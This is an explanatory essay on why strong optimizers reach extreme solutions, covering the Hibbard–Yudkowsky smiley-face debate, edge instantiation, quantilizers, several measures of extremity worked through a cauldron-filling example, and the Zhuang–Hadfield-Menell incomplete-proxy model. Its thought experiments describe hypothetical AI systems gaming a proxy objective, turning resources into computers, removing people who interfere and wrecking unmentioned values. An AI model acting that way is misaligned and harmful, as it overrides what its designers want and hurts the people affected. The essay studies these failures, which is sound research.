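# What counts as an extreme solution, and whether extremity itself is dangerous

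## Extreme solutions and the two explanations of why they do harm

An optimizer is a process that searches through possible solutions to a problem and favours the ones that score highest on some objective. Strong optimizers often find solutions that look strange to the people who set the objective, and these solutions are called extreme. A solution is extreme only relative to something else, such as what humans would ordinarily do, and only on some stated measure, such as size, cost or probability. The literature on AI safety tends to regard extreme solutions as harmful, and there are two competing explanations of why. The misspecification explanation is that they do harm only because the objective was wrong. The extremity explanation is that distance from the familiar is itself dangerous, whatever the objective.

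### The smiling faces

The best-known example grew out of an argument between Bill Hibbard, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, or MIRI). In *Super-intelligent Machines*, Hibbard (2001) argued that laws could not keep a very capable machine safe, because laws are ambiguous and the machine might look for loopholes in them. He proposed building in values instead. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognize happiness and unhappiness in human faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire that recognizer into a more complex machine, so that signs of human happiness would reinforce whatever behaviour had produced them. Hibbard saw some of the danger himself and warned against reducing the machine's values to one number, such as average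 human happiness, because the death of unhappy people would raise the average.

Yudkowsky thought the danger went much further. Hibbard (2003), in *SIAI's flawed friendliness analysis*, quotes his objection that a euphoric drug would satisfy the recognizer, and so would quintillions of "tiny little micromachined mannequins". Hibbard replied that any truly intelligent mind would build a model of the world in which human happiness goes with family life, shelter, freedom and meaningful work, and act on it. Three years later Yudkowsky repeated the objection in a draft book chapter, replacing the mannequins with a galaxy tiled with microscopic smiley-faces. Hibbard (2006), in *Reply to AIRisk*, called this contradictory because it assumes an AI clever enough to control a galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley-face from a human one.

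Later retellings, including Yudkowsky's own, reduce the proposal to an AI with the goal of making humans smile. That is unfair to Hibbard, but the simple version is useful for defining terms. The designers want people to be happy, presumably in ways those people would endorse. The true objective would be a function that scored every outcome by what the designers actually value. Nobody can write that function down, so the designers give the machine a proxy objective that it can compute, the number of smiles its recognizer counts. Any difference between the two objectives is called misspecification. Here the difference is large, because the proxy scores a molecular smile as highly as a child's grin.

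A reference distribution gives the probabilities of the solutions one would ordinarily see. For smiles, nearly all the probability is on living human faces, a little is on portraits and cartoons, and practically none is on anything too small to see. Relative to that distribution, a microscopic face is extreme in size, and a galaxy full of them is also extreme in number.

Yudkowsky calls this pattern edge instantiation. His wiki page *Edge instantiation*, which he last edited in 2016, defines it as the tendency of the maximum of most objectives to lie at an edge of the space of solutions, at a point that people find a "weird extreme". A solution can lie at an edge without seeming weird, as a jug filled to the brim does. An edge solution causes trouble when it is also one that the designers never pictured when they worded the objective.

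### Whether a clever machine would make the mistake

Hibbard naturally objects that such an AI would have to be both clever and stupid. Yudkowsky answers by distinguishing the ability to tell two things apart from the way a system sorts them under a concept. A superintelligent machine could undoubtedly see that a molecular smiley is not a human face, but the dispute is about whether its learned rule would classify the smiley as a "smile". Yudkowsky (2006), in *Two draft papers*, wrote that people tend to measure stupidity by distance from their own criterion, so an AI with a different criterion looks foolish to them when it is merely different. The learned rule is also part of the machine, not an instruction that the machine reads and can question.

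Yudkowsky illustrates the point with a toy model in a later essay, *Magical Categories*. A system trains on a handful of labelled examples, with smiles as positives and frowns, cats, a boat and a car as negatives, and then encounters galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley-faces. One rule that fits the training labels perfectly counts the molecular faces as smiles, and another that fits them equally well does not. Which rule the system follows depends on how it generalizes, and nothing guarantees that it generalizes as its designers would. Even for black-and-white images 256 pixels on a side, there are 2^65,536 possible images and 2^(2^65,536) ways to divide them into smiles and non-smiles.

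Hibbard objected that Yudkowsky had shown no general problem, only particular examples that fail in trivial ways. The objection has some force, because the toy model shows that training data leave the rule open, but not that a good recognizer would settle on the bad rule. But Yudkowsky also argues that the system could do harm even with a flawless recognizer, one that counts as smiles exactly the human expressions Hibbard would. While the system is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it seems to work. Once it is strong enough, it can score higher by taking human faces, wiring them into permanent smiles and copying them. Since the recognizer still identifies smiles correctly, the mistake is using smiles to stand for happiness at all.

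### Why maximization reaches odd cases

A vague objective might by itself lead to an occasional surprise. If a machine picked at random from everything its rule counts as a smile, some picks would be peculiar. Yudkowsky stresses that edge instantiation works differently, because the machine picks the option that scores highest, and it is no accident that this option lies at an edge.

Suppose the stock of matter is fixed. A face of half the diameter, scaled down in proportion, uses an eighth of the material, so the same stock yields eight times as many faces. At a thousandth of the diameter, it yields a billion times as many. The score counts faces regardless of their size, so every reduction raises it, and the search stops only when physics allows no smaller face. Maximizing the number of faces therefore makes each one as small as possible, although nobody thought to mention size. The stronger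 the optimization pressure, meaning the more strongly the process favours high scorers over ordinary solutions, the more reliably it produces this result.

Forbidding one extreme solution does not make a machine choose an ordinary one. In Yudkowsky's sorcerer's apprentice example, a machine told to fill a cauldron floods the workshop because its score rises with the amount of water. If its makers forbid it to move more than 50 kilograms of material, it can use those 50 kilograms to build other machines that flood the workshop, so the highest-scoring plan is still extreme. Capping the score also helps less than one would expect. Suppose the score is 1 if the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water and 0 otherwise. Pouring in four buckets might secure that outcome with probability 0.999, and filling the workshop with machines that keep refilling the cauldron might secure it with probability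 0.9999. A machine that maximizes its expected score will choose the second plan, although the score no longer rewards extra water.

These are thought experiments, and how convincing they are depends on the mechanism they illustrate. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, described that mechanism in general terms in a comment on Edge.org. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) records the comment as a late addition to the discussion there, and Neth reproduces it in *Against Proxy Optimization*. He wrote that when a system optimizes a function of n variables but the objective depends on only k of them, it will often push the remaining variables to extreme values. If people care about one of those variables, the result may be highly undesirable. Russell compared this to the story of King Midas, in which "you get exactly what you ask for,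 not what you want."

The word "often" matters in that remark because optimization doesn't always change a variable that the objective leaves out, even if the true objective depends on it. The variable changes when it competes with something the objective does mention. The matter in one large face could have made several smaller ones, and the land under a forest could hold a factory, if the score counts only the factory's output. A formal model by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, which Neth examines, makes this intuition precise under assumptions about such trade-offs. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that maximizes human safety and drives human freedom to zero, because freedom creates risk and the objective gives it no credit.

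### The case for blaming the objective

The misspecification explanation starts from the condition in Russell's remark. Extreme values are bad if people care about the variable that takes them. If the objective included everything people care about, nobody would mind whatever the optimizer drove to an extreme.

Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to make extreme solutions look frightening, concedes in principle that an extreme solution need not do harm. His account of edge instantiation lists among its premises that human values are complex. If values were extremely simple, he says, people could specify them in full, and the most extreme strategy, the one with the highest score, would be what they really wanted. He does not think that values are simple. *Complexity of value* describes the view that an AI would need a large amount of data in its objective to act rightly with no further recourse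 to humans. The concession is therefore about an imaginary case.

On this view, extremity is a symptom of a flawed objective. The microscopic faces reveal an error that was always in the objective but did no harm while the machine could raise its score only by cheering people up. An engineer who sees a bizarre solution should look for what the objective left out.

The explanation's weakness is that it is nearly true by definition. If the true objective scores everything the designers value, then every bad outcome must score badly on it, and a proxy that ranked such an outcome first must have been wrong. No disaster could therefore be evidence against the explanation. Designers can use it to locate the error after the harm has appeared, but it gives them little help in finding the error beforehand.

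### The case for blaming distance itself

The extremity explanation is appealing because unrelated objectives often lead to the same harm. MIRI gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to compute as many digits of pi as possible. More computers mean more digits, so the best plan turns all available resources into computers and removes anyone who might interfere. Resources help with almost any goal, so the same argument applies to almost all of them. When counting smiles, filling cauldrons and computing pi all lead to the same harm, the cause can seem to be how hard the machine pursues its objective rather than the objective itself.

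A defender of the misspecification explanation can reply that these objectives all leave out the people and places that stand in the way. The phrase "almost any goal" allows for a goal that includes them.

A reason for thinking extremity itself is dangerous that is harder to dismiss is that extreme solutions are difficult to check. Yudkowsky points out that advanced systems search a larger space of solutions than people can, so nobody should trust an attempt to picture every strategy and confirm that the best-scoring one is safe. Familiar solutions have a record of consequences, but with a solution unlike anything tried before, designers can rely only on how well it scores on the objective. This ignorance does no damage if the objective is right, but they may have no way of knowing that it is.

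### Extremity as a measure of ignorance

That consideration suggests an intermediate position, that extremity is more dangerous the less we know about value far from the reference distribution. On this view, distance matters because we usually know less about value the farther we go from that distribution.

Joe Carlsmith, in an essay from his series on otherness and control in the age of AGI, gives the argument that comes closest to supporting the view that extremity itself is dangerous. Suppose an objective is close enough to the true one that the two correlate among familiar solutions. Extreme optimization searches a much larger space, where the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely, a maximal score on the slightly wrong objective carries no information about true value. One should then expect the solution to be only as good, on average, as a point picked at random from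 the space, and most arrangements of matter have almost no value. Carlsmith does not call the argument airtight. It needs an explanation of when and why the correlation fails, and it does not apply to a proxy that stays correlated even under extreme optimization. This weakening of the link between a proxy and a goal under optimization is a Goodhart effect, which is related to but distinct from edge instantiation.

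The ignorance may go beyond a faulty proxy, because people may not yet know the right answer in extreme cases. Carlsmith quotes the blogger Scott Alexander, who says that moral systems agree about ordinary cases, such as theft from the poor, because people built them to fit those cases. In extreme cases, the systems disagree. In Alexander's examples, utilitarianism would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and religious morality would have everyone spend all their time singing songs of praise inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. Yudkowsky makes a similar point with the case of Terri Schiavo, an American woman whose life support became the subject of a moral dispute. A machine trained on pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have learned whether to switch it off, since nobody there had faced the question. People would have to reach an answer through argument,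 and they have not yet imagined most of the borderline cases that a powerful technology could create.

Two imaginary projects show how the three positions differ. One is a bridge far more slender than any that exists, built for a purpose everyone understands and with loads engineers can calculate. The other is an equally unprecedented treatment that changes what people want. Under the misspecification explanation, neither is dangerous if its objective is right, while under the extremity explanation both are. Under the intermediate position, the treatment is much more dangerous than the bridge, because people know what a good bridge is but don't know how to value a change in their own wants.

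### Limiting the search or repairing the objective

If misspecification does all the harm, the remedy is a better objective, and limiting the search only rules out good solutions that happen to be unusual. If distance does harm by itself, the search needs a limit even when the objective has been carefully repaired. A quantilizer, for example, samples at random from the top-scoring fraction of a reference distribution instead of taking the maximum. Under the intermediate position, the limit can loosen as people learn more about the value of unfamiliar solutions.

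Yudkowsky says that, unless someone finds another way out, a powerful AI must have an objective that covers everything people care about, be a limited optimizer that finds only solutions people would call non-extreme, or avoid large impacts in general. Repairing the objective can open another loophole. When Hibbard amended his proposal in 2004 so that agreement from recognized humans would reinforce the machine's idea of happiness, Yudkowsky answered that the machine could then mass-produce things that fit its own concept of people agreeing. Limiting the search leaves the objective as ambiguous as before and removes only the systematic tendency to exploit the ambiguity.

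Trial and error will not easily show which remedy a system needs. A weak system can reach only ordinary solutions, so it behaves well whether its objective is good or bad, and the difference appears when new options open up. Anyone setting a limit must also specify which departures from the ordinary it forbids. The microscopic faces are extreme in size, but a person on Yudkowsky's euphoric drug has a normal human smile, which is extreme only if the measure takes into account how it was produced.

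## How to measure how extreme a solution is

People who call a solution extreme rarely say which measure they are using. At least six are in use, and they can rank the same two solutions differently. A small example shows where they differ.

### Five ways to fill a cauldron

In this example, the cauldron-filling machine from earlier has five plans to choose from, and the numbers are invented. The reference distribution gives the probability that a human apprentice, given the same order and left alone, would follow each plan. A plan's score is the probability that the cauldron holds at least four buckets of water the next morning.

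| Plan | Reference probability | Score | Litres spilled |
|---|---|---|---|
| A. Pour four buckets, then stop | 0.8999 | 0.990 | 0 |
| B. Pour five buckets | 0.09 | 0.993 | 2 |
| C. Stand guard and refill all night | 0.0099 | 0.997 | 0 |
| D. Flood the workshop | 0.0001 | 0.9999 | 4,000 |
| E. Rig an unusual siphon that delivers exactly four buckets | 0.0001 | 0.990 | 0 |

The designers want a full cauldron and a dry workshop, but the score covers only the cauldron. Water on the floor is an unmentioned feature, meaning the true objective depends on it but the proxy (the score) leaves it out. Plan D scores highest and is the only plan that does serious harm.

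### Rank in score

*Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008) proposes measuring an optimizer by the fraction of possible outcomes that are at least as good, by the optimizer's own preferences, as the one it achieved. The score in bits is the base-two logarithm of the fraction's reciprocal, so each extra bit means the fraction is half as large. Achieving the second-best of eight outcomes scores 2 bits, because two of the eight are at least as good, and a one-in-a-million outcome scores about 19.9.

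If some outcomes are likelier than others to begin with, a probability replaces the count:

score rank = −log₂ P(score ≥ s)

Here s is the solution's score, and P is the probability, under the reference, of a result at least as good as the one achieved. A p-value is defined the same way.

Every plan for the cauldron scores at least 0.990, so A and E have a score rank of 0 bits. An apprentice does at least as well as B with probability 0.1, which gives 3.3 bits. The probability is 0.01 for C, or 6.6 bits, and 0.0001 for D, or 13.3 bits. A quantilizer uses the same ordering when it samples from the top fraction of the reference.

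The measure depends only on where a solution ranks in the preference order. A commenter on *Measuring Optimization Power* imagined an AI whose only goal is that a coin not come up heads on its next toss. The AI vaporizes the coin, then builds a Dyson sphere, a shell of collectors around a star, to power endless checks that the coin is gone. A coin left alone would avoid heads about half the time, so the AI scores slightly less than 1 bit.

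Score rank also ignores the size of the gaps between scores. D is 13.3 bits up the ranking, although its score is only 0.0099 higher than A's. *How to measure optimisation power*, a post on the forum Less Wrong, criticises rank for this and concludes that an AI whose solution is ten thousand bits harder to find than a human's, but only slightly better, is nothing to fear. That conclusion holds only if the score includes everything that matters. In the cauldron example, D is only slightly better than A, yet it puts 4,000 litres on the floor because the score does not count them.

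*Towards Measures of Optimisation* tries to repair this by giving weight to the gaps between scores. It measures each score upwards from the worst possible outcome, then calculates what share of the reference's average score comes from outcomes at least as good as the one achieved. On this version D gets 8.4 bits instead of 13.3. But the figure depends on which outcome is the worst. If we add a sixth plan, smashing the cauldron, which has a score of 0 and which no apprentice would ever choose, D's figure goes back to 13.3 bits, although nothing about D or the apprentices has changed. The post acknowledges this problem and goes on to look for a better measure.

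### Rarity

The rarity of a solution is −log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the reference probability of that solution itself. Plan A has a rarity of 0.2 bits, B of 3.5, C of 6.7, and D and E of 13.3 each.

Rarity and score rank nearly match for the first four plans, because the better-scoring plans in this example are also less common. They differ for plan E, the siphon. Hardly any apprentice would think of it, so it is as rare as the flood in plan D, but it scores no better than four ordinary buckets and spills nothing. Someone who fears extreme solutions because they are unfamiliar should worry about E as much as about D, at least until someone has tried the siphon. But E is no concern to someone who fears them because a strong optimizer seeks them out, since a search for high scores would not favour it.

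### Divergence of a whole policy

Score rank and rarity apply to single solutions. A policy, meaning a rule that gives each possible action some probability, needs a measure that compares two distributions. The usual one is the KL divergence, the average log ratio of their probabilities:

KL(π‖ρ) = Σ π(x) log₂ [π(x) / ρ(x)]

Here π is the machine's policy, ρ is the reference, and the sum runs over all plans. The divergence is zero when the two agree and grows as the policy favours plans that are unlikely under the reference. If the machine always picks the same plan, the divergence equals that plan's rarity, which is 6.7 bits for standing guard and 13.3 bits for flooding.

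The measure can mislead when applied to mixed policies. Suppose the machine behaves like an ordinary apprentice on half the nights and floods the workshop on the other half. Its divergence is only about 5.6 bits, because the ordinary nights lower the average. By this measure, a machine that floods the workshop half the time is closer to human behaviour than one that harmlessly stands guard every night.

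The divergence is useful for tracking how a policy changes as optimization pressure rises. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) defines an optimizer as a function that starts from an initial distribution and moves probability towards high scores. At power k = 0 it leaves the distribution unchanged, and as k grows without limit it concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring states. The paper's main example, the Boltzmann optimizer, multiplies each state's initial probability by e^(k × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1.

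In the cauldron example, the scores are so close together that k has to be large before the machine's behaviour changes much. At k = 1,000, the machine stands guard on about 70 per cent of nights and floods the workshop on about 13 per cent, and its divergence from the apprentices is 5.4 bits. At k = 3,000, it floods the workshop on 98 per cent of nights. Over a wide range of k, its most common behaviour is standing guard, the over-conscientious plan C, so someone who saw only a few nights might think that more pressure just makes the machine more careful.

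When a policy acts many times in a row, the measure also depends on which distributions we compare. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) uses the expected KL divergence between the action distributions of a policy and its reference policy. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) instead compares occupancy measures, which record how often a policy visits each state and what it does there.

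Comparing actions step by step can miss a small deviation whose consequences last. Suppose a machine makes one decision a minute for eight hours, and an apprentice who has opened the tap forgets to close it one time in a thousand. A machine that always leaves the tap open diverges from the apprentice by about 10 bits, all in a single decision. Averaged over 480 minutes, that is only about 0.02 bits a minute. But the machine spends nearly all eight hours in a flooded workshop, where an apprentice hardly ever is, so the divergence between their occupancy measures is nearly 10 bits.

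### Limits, changes and surprises

One measure of extremity is the number of variables at a limit. Russell's remark that optimizers push neglected variables to extreme values uses "extreme" in this sense. In the cauldron example, the litres on the floor can range from 0 to 4,000, the most the workshop can hold, and the hours on guard can range from 0 to the whole night. Plan C reaches the upper limit on hours, and plan D reaches the upper limit on litres. Plans A, B and E reach neither upper limit.

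Counting variables at their limits requires no probabilities, but someone must decide which variables and which limits matter. If lower limits such as zero count, plan A has two variables at a limit, because the floor is completely dry and nobody stands guard. Plan A would then be as extreme as the flood, and only plan B, which leaves a puddle, would have fewer than two variables at a limit.

Another approach is to measure how much a solution changes the world compared with a baseline:

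change = Σ wᵢ |xᵢ − bᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the value of a variable after the plan, bᵢ is its value in the baseline, and wᵢ is the weight someone has chosen for it. If only the floor counts and the baseline is a dry floor, the change is the number of litres spilled. *How to measure optimisation power* similarly suggests taking measures meant to keep an AI's impact small and using them in reverse, to detect large departures from the status quo.

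A solution may also be extreme because the designers did not foresee it. There is no standard formula for this, and the crudest measure is whether the solution is on a list of the options they had in mind. Suppose they pictured plans with four buckets, or five if the machine was clumsy. Then C, D and E are all unforeseen. If the designers gave every plan a probability, they could measure their surprise in bits, but this would be rarity again, with their own expectations as the reference. Yudkowsky calls the highest-scoring solution an unforeseen maximum if the designers never thought of it.

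The measures give the five plans these values:

| Plan | Score rank (bits) | Rarity (bits) | Upper limits reached | Litres on the floor | Foreseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A. Four buckets | 0 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| B. Five buckets | 3.3 | 3.5 | 0 | 2 | yes |
| C. Guard all night | 6.6 | 6.7 | 1 | 0 | no |
| D. Flood | 13.3 | 13.3 | 1 | 4,000 | no |
| E. Siphon | 0 | 13.3 | 0 | 0 | no |

Plan D is at or near the top on every measure, which may be why people who have D in mind feel no need to say which measure they are using. The order of the other plans depends on the measure. C is twice as extreme as B by score rank, although B wets the floor and C does not. The siphon ties with the flood on rarity and with the four buckets on score rank. The litres column matches the harm best, but only because the example assumes that the designers care about the floor. If the apprentice's sleep also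 mattered, C would no longer count as no change.

Even a good measure of change would miss some extreme solutions. Yudkowsky points out, in his discussion of edge instantiation, that an extreme reading of an instruction need not have a large impact. A machine told to "fill the cauldron" could line it with so much clay that a single cup of water filled it to the brim. Nobody intended that, but it would have little effect on the rest of the workshop. A single molecular smiley-face is as bizarre a smile as a galaxy of them, but it changes almost nothing. A penalty on impact would prevent the galaxy of smiley-faces but not the clay-lined cauldron.

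### How the description changes the answer

A deeper problem with rarity is that it can rank outcomes wrongly even when the reference distribution is known exactly. If a coin has a 0.6 probability of heads on each toss, the most likely sequence of 1,000 tosses is all heads, because replacing any head with a tail lowers the probability. That sequence has a rarity of 737 bits, compared with 971 bits for any particular sequence with 600 heads, so measuring extremity by rarity makes 1,000 heads in a row the least extreme result.

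Anyone who saw 1,000 heads in 1,000 tosses would suspect the coin. The average number of heads is 600 and the standard deviation is about 15.5, so a count of 1,000 lies about 26 standard deviations from the mean. All heads is the likeliest result if the observer records the order of the tosses, but if the observer records only the number of heads, it is vastly less probable than a total near the average. A total of exactly 600 has a rarity of 5.3 bits because a vast number of sequences produce it, while a total of 1,000 still has a rarity of 737 bits because only one does.

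Information theory's concept of a typical set gives a partial answer. *SCOPED* (2025), a paper on detecting unfamiliar inputs to AI models, gives the standard definition, under which a sequence of draws is typical if its average rarity per draw is within a small margin of the distribution's entropy, the expected rarity of a draw. For this coin the entropy is 0.971 bits per toss. A sequence with 600 heads matches it almost exactly. The sequence of a thousand heads averages only 0.737 bits, so it is too probable to count as typical if the margin is narrower than 0.234 bits.

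The same thing happens with images. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (2019) considers a simple bell-curve model of images in which a plain grey picture has the highest probability density. Samples from the model almost never look like that picture, because far more images lie a moderate distance from it than close to it. A plain grey picture would therefore be strange output, despite having the highest density.

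Testing for typicality still leaves the result dependent on how outcomes are described. *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* (Le Lan and Dinh, 2020) starts from the principle that whether something is an outlier should not depend on the coordinates used to describe it, as long as changing coordinates loses no information. Probability density violates this principle because it rises where a change of coordinates brings points closer together and falls where it spreads them apart. Le Lan and Dinh prove that, for continuous outcomes, a suitable change of coordinates can give every point almost any density. With two or more dimensions, it can swap the densities of an ordinary point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged. The tests for low density and for typicality then both give the wrong answer, even though they use the true distribution.

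They illustrate this with a picture made almost entirely of near-black pixels, with a few white ones and even fewer in one dark shade of grey. The white pixels stand out to the eye, but they have the same density as the black ones because they all fall within a tiny range of colour values, while the black ones spread over a much larger range. Both tests pick out only the dark grey pixels, which a viewer would hardly notice.

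Le Lan and Dinh's theorems concern continuous quantities, but they note that a similar problem arises with separate options, whose probabilities depend on how someone divides them up. In the cauldron example, listing A and E as one plan, "deliver four buckets and stop", lowers the siphon's rarity from 13.3 bits to 0.2. Someone could also split A into 8,999 equally likely variants, using details such as which foot the apprentice starts on and how long he rests between buckets. Each variant would then have a probability of 0.0001, making it as rare as the flood.

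Neither change affects score rank. However finely we divide the plans, every variant of A still scores 0.990, and the probability of scoring at least that much is still 1. This is a considerable advantage over rarity, and it comes from grouping solutions by score. For the same reason, if the score doesn't account for the floor, score rank can't distinguish a plan that wets the floor from one that doesn't.

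The KL divergence also stays the same when someone relabels the options, because relabeling affects both distributions in the ratio equally. Le Lan and Dinh recommend ratios for detecting outliers for this reason. The drawback, they add, is that someone has to choose the distribution in the denominator and state that choice explicitly.

### Which reference to measure against

The simplest reference distribution gives every option the same probability. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) starts from a uniform distribution over policies and treats optimization pressure as the freedom to move away from it. Yudkowsky's original count of outcomes does much the same. But a uniform reference makes ordinary competence count as extreme. Almost every sequence of movements a robot could make leaves the cauldron empty, so pouring four buckets and stopping would score an enormous number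 of bits.

One reader of Yudkowsky's post compared two tasks with ten-million-bit outputs. The first requires that no two neighbouring bits differ, so it has only two solutions, all zeros or all ones, and a score rank of 9,999,999 bits. The second requires a sound file of a pleasant song, which has far more solutions and so gives a lower score. Yet a beginner could program the first task in a few lines, and hardly anyone could do so for the second. Yudkowsky replied that the first task looks easy only because the reader sees the short program at once, and that it would be harder for a mind guessing at random. He also writes in the post that people give obvious solutions a high probability without noticing the thought behind them. People therefore judge how extreme a solution is against a reference that already includes a good deal of intelligence.

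Human actions are the natural way to build that in, and the cauldron example uses them. They have three drawbacks. People sometimes do terrible things, and a solution does not become safe because one apprentice in ten would try it. A solution better than any human has found, such as a new drug, will always look extreme. And nobody has the full distribution of what people would do, only a sample of what they did, so in practice engineers train a model to predict people and use it as the reference. In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) show mathematically that keeping the KL divergence from such a predictor small is not a reliable way to control an advanced system, even when the person it predicts is trustworthy. They found some supporting evidence in an experiment with a language model, though they considered the systems of the time too weak to show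 the full failure. One reason for the problem is that a cautious predictor must give some probability to things it has never seen the person do, and those may include things the person would never do.

If the reference is the training data itself, it reflects only what somebody happened to record, so a common mistake counts as ordinary and a sensible action that nobody recorded counts as extreme. Models of the data can also fail to detect unfamiliar inputs. Le Lan and Dinh cite several studies in which models trained on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images, did not flag pictures from another collection, SVHN, as unusual. A poor reference also limits how well a system kept close to it can perform, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* notes for tasks that have no good reference policy.

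The status quo is an ambiguous baseline, because it can mean the world before the machine acts or the world as it would have become without the machine. The two differ whenever something is already changing. Suppose a pipe in the workshop has just burst and will put 4,000 litres of water on the floor by morning. Compared with a night on which the machine does nothing, repairing the pipe is a change of 4,000 litres and letting the flood happen is no change. Compared with the dry floor of the evening before, the repair is no change and the flood is a large one. A measure that favours the repair must therefore use the dry floor as its baseline. But if a customer is due to collect the cauldron, comparing the world with its earlier state would count the customer's visit as a disturbance that the machine ought to prevent.

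*Towards Measures of Optimisation* measures optimisation against a default distribution, which is what one expects to happen if one does nothing or takes some standard action. A commenter objected that finding the right default "is the entire problem". He argued that getting a taco is easy in Berkeley and hard in a desert, but to know how hard it is in either place, one must already know what usually happens there, which is close to what one wanted to measure. The objection also applies to extremity, because much of the judgement about what is extreme goes into choosing the default.

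The designers' own list of options is explicit, and it captures one real danger, which is that nobody has checked the options that aren't on it. But it depends on what the designers happened to think of. A designer who knows the story of the sorcerer's apprentice will include flooding, so plan D won't surprise her, though it does just as much damage. The siphon may surprise her and be perfectly safe. What counts as being on the list also depends on its wording. If the list includes "use buckets until the cauldron is full", it is unclear whether that covers standing guard all night with a bucket.

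The choice of reference matters less as optimization pressure rises. Cross and colleagues require an optimizer's starting distribution to give every state of the world some probability, and they call a machine's objective catastrophic only if enough pressure leads to disaster from every such distribution. With the Boltzmann optimizer, flooding the workshop overtakes standing guard as the machine's most common plan at a power of about 1,585. If apprentices flooded the workshop once in a hundred million nights instead of once in ten thousand, this would happen at about 4,760. Making the flood ten thousand times rarer in the reference only triples the power needed, because the power acts through an exponent. Only a reference that gave the flood zero probability would rule it out at every level of pressure.

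## How an incomplete objective makes extreme solutions harmful

Enough optimization pressure leads to the option that scores highest on the proxy, almost regardless of the reference. The harm therefore depends on how that option scores on the true objective. Several mathematical models show when it scores badly, and the best known concerns an objective that leaves something out.

### A world of competing features

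*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a state of the world by L numbers, one for each feature that people care about. Raising any feature while the others stay the same raises the true objective. Each feature has a lowest possible value. Each state also has a cost, which rises if any feature rises while the others stay the same, and a state is feasible only if its cost is within a fixed limit. Once the world reaches that limit, raising one feature requires lowering another.

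The machine receives a proxy objective that depends on only some of the features and increases with each of them. The machine changes the world gradually, passing only through feasible states, and in the long run its proxy score approaches the highest feasible score. The model puts no other restriction on how the machine gets there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's example is a system that recommends content. Its four features are advertising revenue, the quality of users' engagement, the diversity of the content and the well-being of the community. True value is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can be at most 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and the space on the screen. The designers can measure revenue easily and engagement quality with more difficulty, so they put those two in the proxy. As the system optimizes the proxy, true value rises at first, levels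 off and then falls quickly. True value is eventually lost whichever two features the proxy contains.

The best state gives each feature a value of 5, for a total of 20. If no feature can fall below zero, the proxy's optimum gives revenue and engagement about 7.07 each and leaves diversity and well-being at zero, for a total of about 14.1. A system that started from a ranking worth 16 would therefore lower the total, even though its proxy score rose throughout.

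### Why unmentioned features fall to their minimum

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if the optimization settles on a final state, every feature the proxy omits is at its lower bound there. Suppose the recommender settled on a state in which community well-being was still above its minimum. Lowering well-being slightly would not change the proxy score, which has no term for it, but would free resources. Using those resources to increase revenue slightly would raise the proxy score. The original state therefore did not have the highest score, so the system could not have settled there.

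This is a provable version of Russell's remark that optimizers often push neglected variables to extreme values. In the model, this always happens because all the features draw on the same limited resources. In the reviews NeurIPS published (2020), one reviewer warned that a cursory reader could miss how much the result depends on its assumptions of strict increase. If lowering a feature saved no resources, the machine would have no reason to lower it.

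The theorem also shows only that the final state is extreme in the sense that some variables are at a limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that such a state "may not even be suboptimal". Neth gives a case with two features, x and y, whose sum may not exceed 5. True value is x + 2y and the proxy is y alone. The machine drives x to its minimum, as the designers would have wanted, because a unit of y is worth twice as much as a unit of x and counts the same toward the limit.

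### The same proxy with two starting points

Neth's main example has a proxy that does fail. The two features might be happiness, x, and beauty, y, and neither can be negative. True value is x + y, and a state is feasible if

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Because of the exponents, each additional unit of a feature takes twice as many resources as the last. By symmetry, the best state has x and y equal, with 2^x = 2^y = 10, so both are about 3.32 and the true value is 6.64. Perhaps nobody can measure beauty (y), so the proxy is x alone. The proxy is highest when y = 0 and 2^x = 19, so x and the true value are both about 4.25.

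If the world starts at (3, 3), true value falls from 6 to 4.25. The model does not fix the route, but suppose the machine uses up the spare resources before it starts to cut y:

| Stage | x | y | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Spare resources used up | 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| y partly sacrificed | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| y nearly gone | 4.2 | 0.70 | 4.90 |
| Proxy's optimum | 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

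Most of the loss comes at the end. When the spare resources run out, a small gain in x lowers y by one and a half times as much. The ratio rises to four at (4, 2) and to nineteen at the proxy's optimum. The last quarter of a unit gained in x lowers y by two units. The proxy score rises so slowly there that anyone watching it would see little change.

If the world starts at (2, 2) instead, the machine ends at the same point, but true value rises from 4 to 4.25. The extreme solution is an improvement because the starting state was poor.

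Neth defines two kinds of loss. The ideal proxy loss is how much worse the proxy's optimum is than the best feasible state, which is about 2.4 from either starting point. It is also the most that anyone should give up to discover the true objective and maximize that instead. The actual proxy loss is how much worse the proxy's optimum is than the starting state, which is 1.75 from (3, 3) and −0.25, a gain, from (2, 2).

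### When losing a feature is worse than doing nothing

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's main theorem is meant to identify when optimizing an incomplete proxy must end badly. It uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness: ignoring the lower bounds, the states that stay within the cost limit and have a true value of at least u must form a closed and bounded set for every number u. Roughly, going too far in any direction leads to a state that either exceeds the cost limit or is undesirable.

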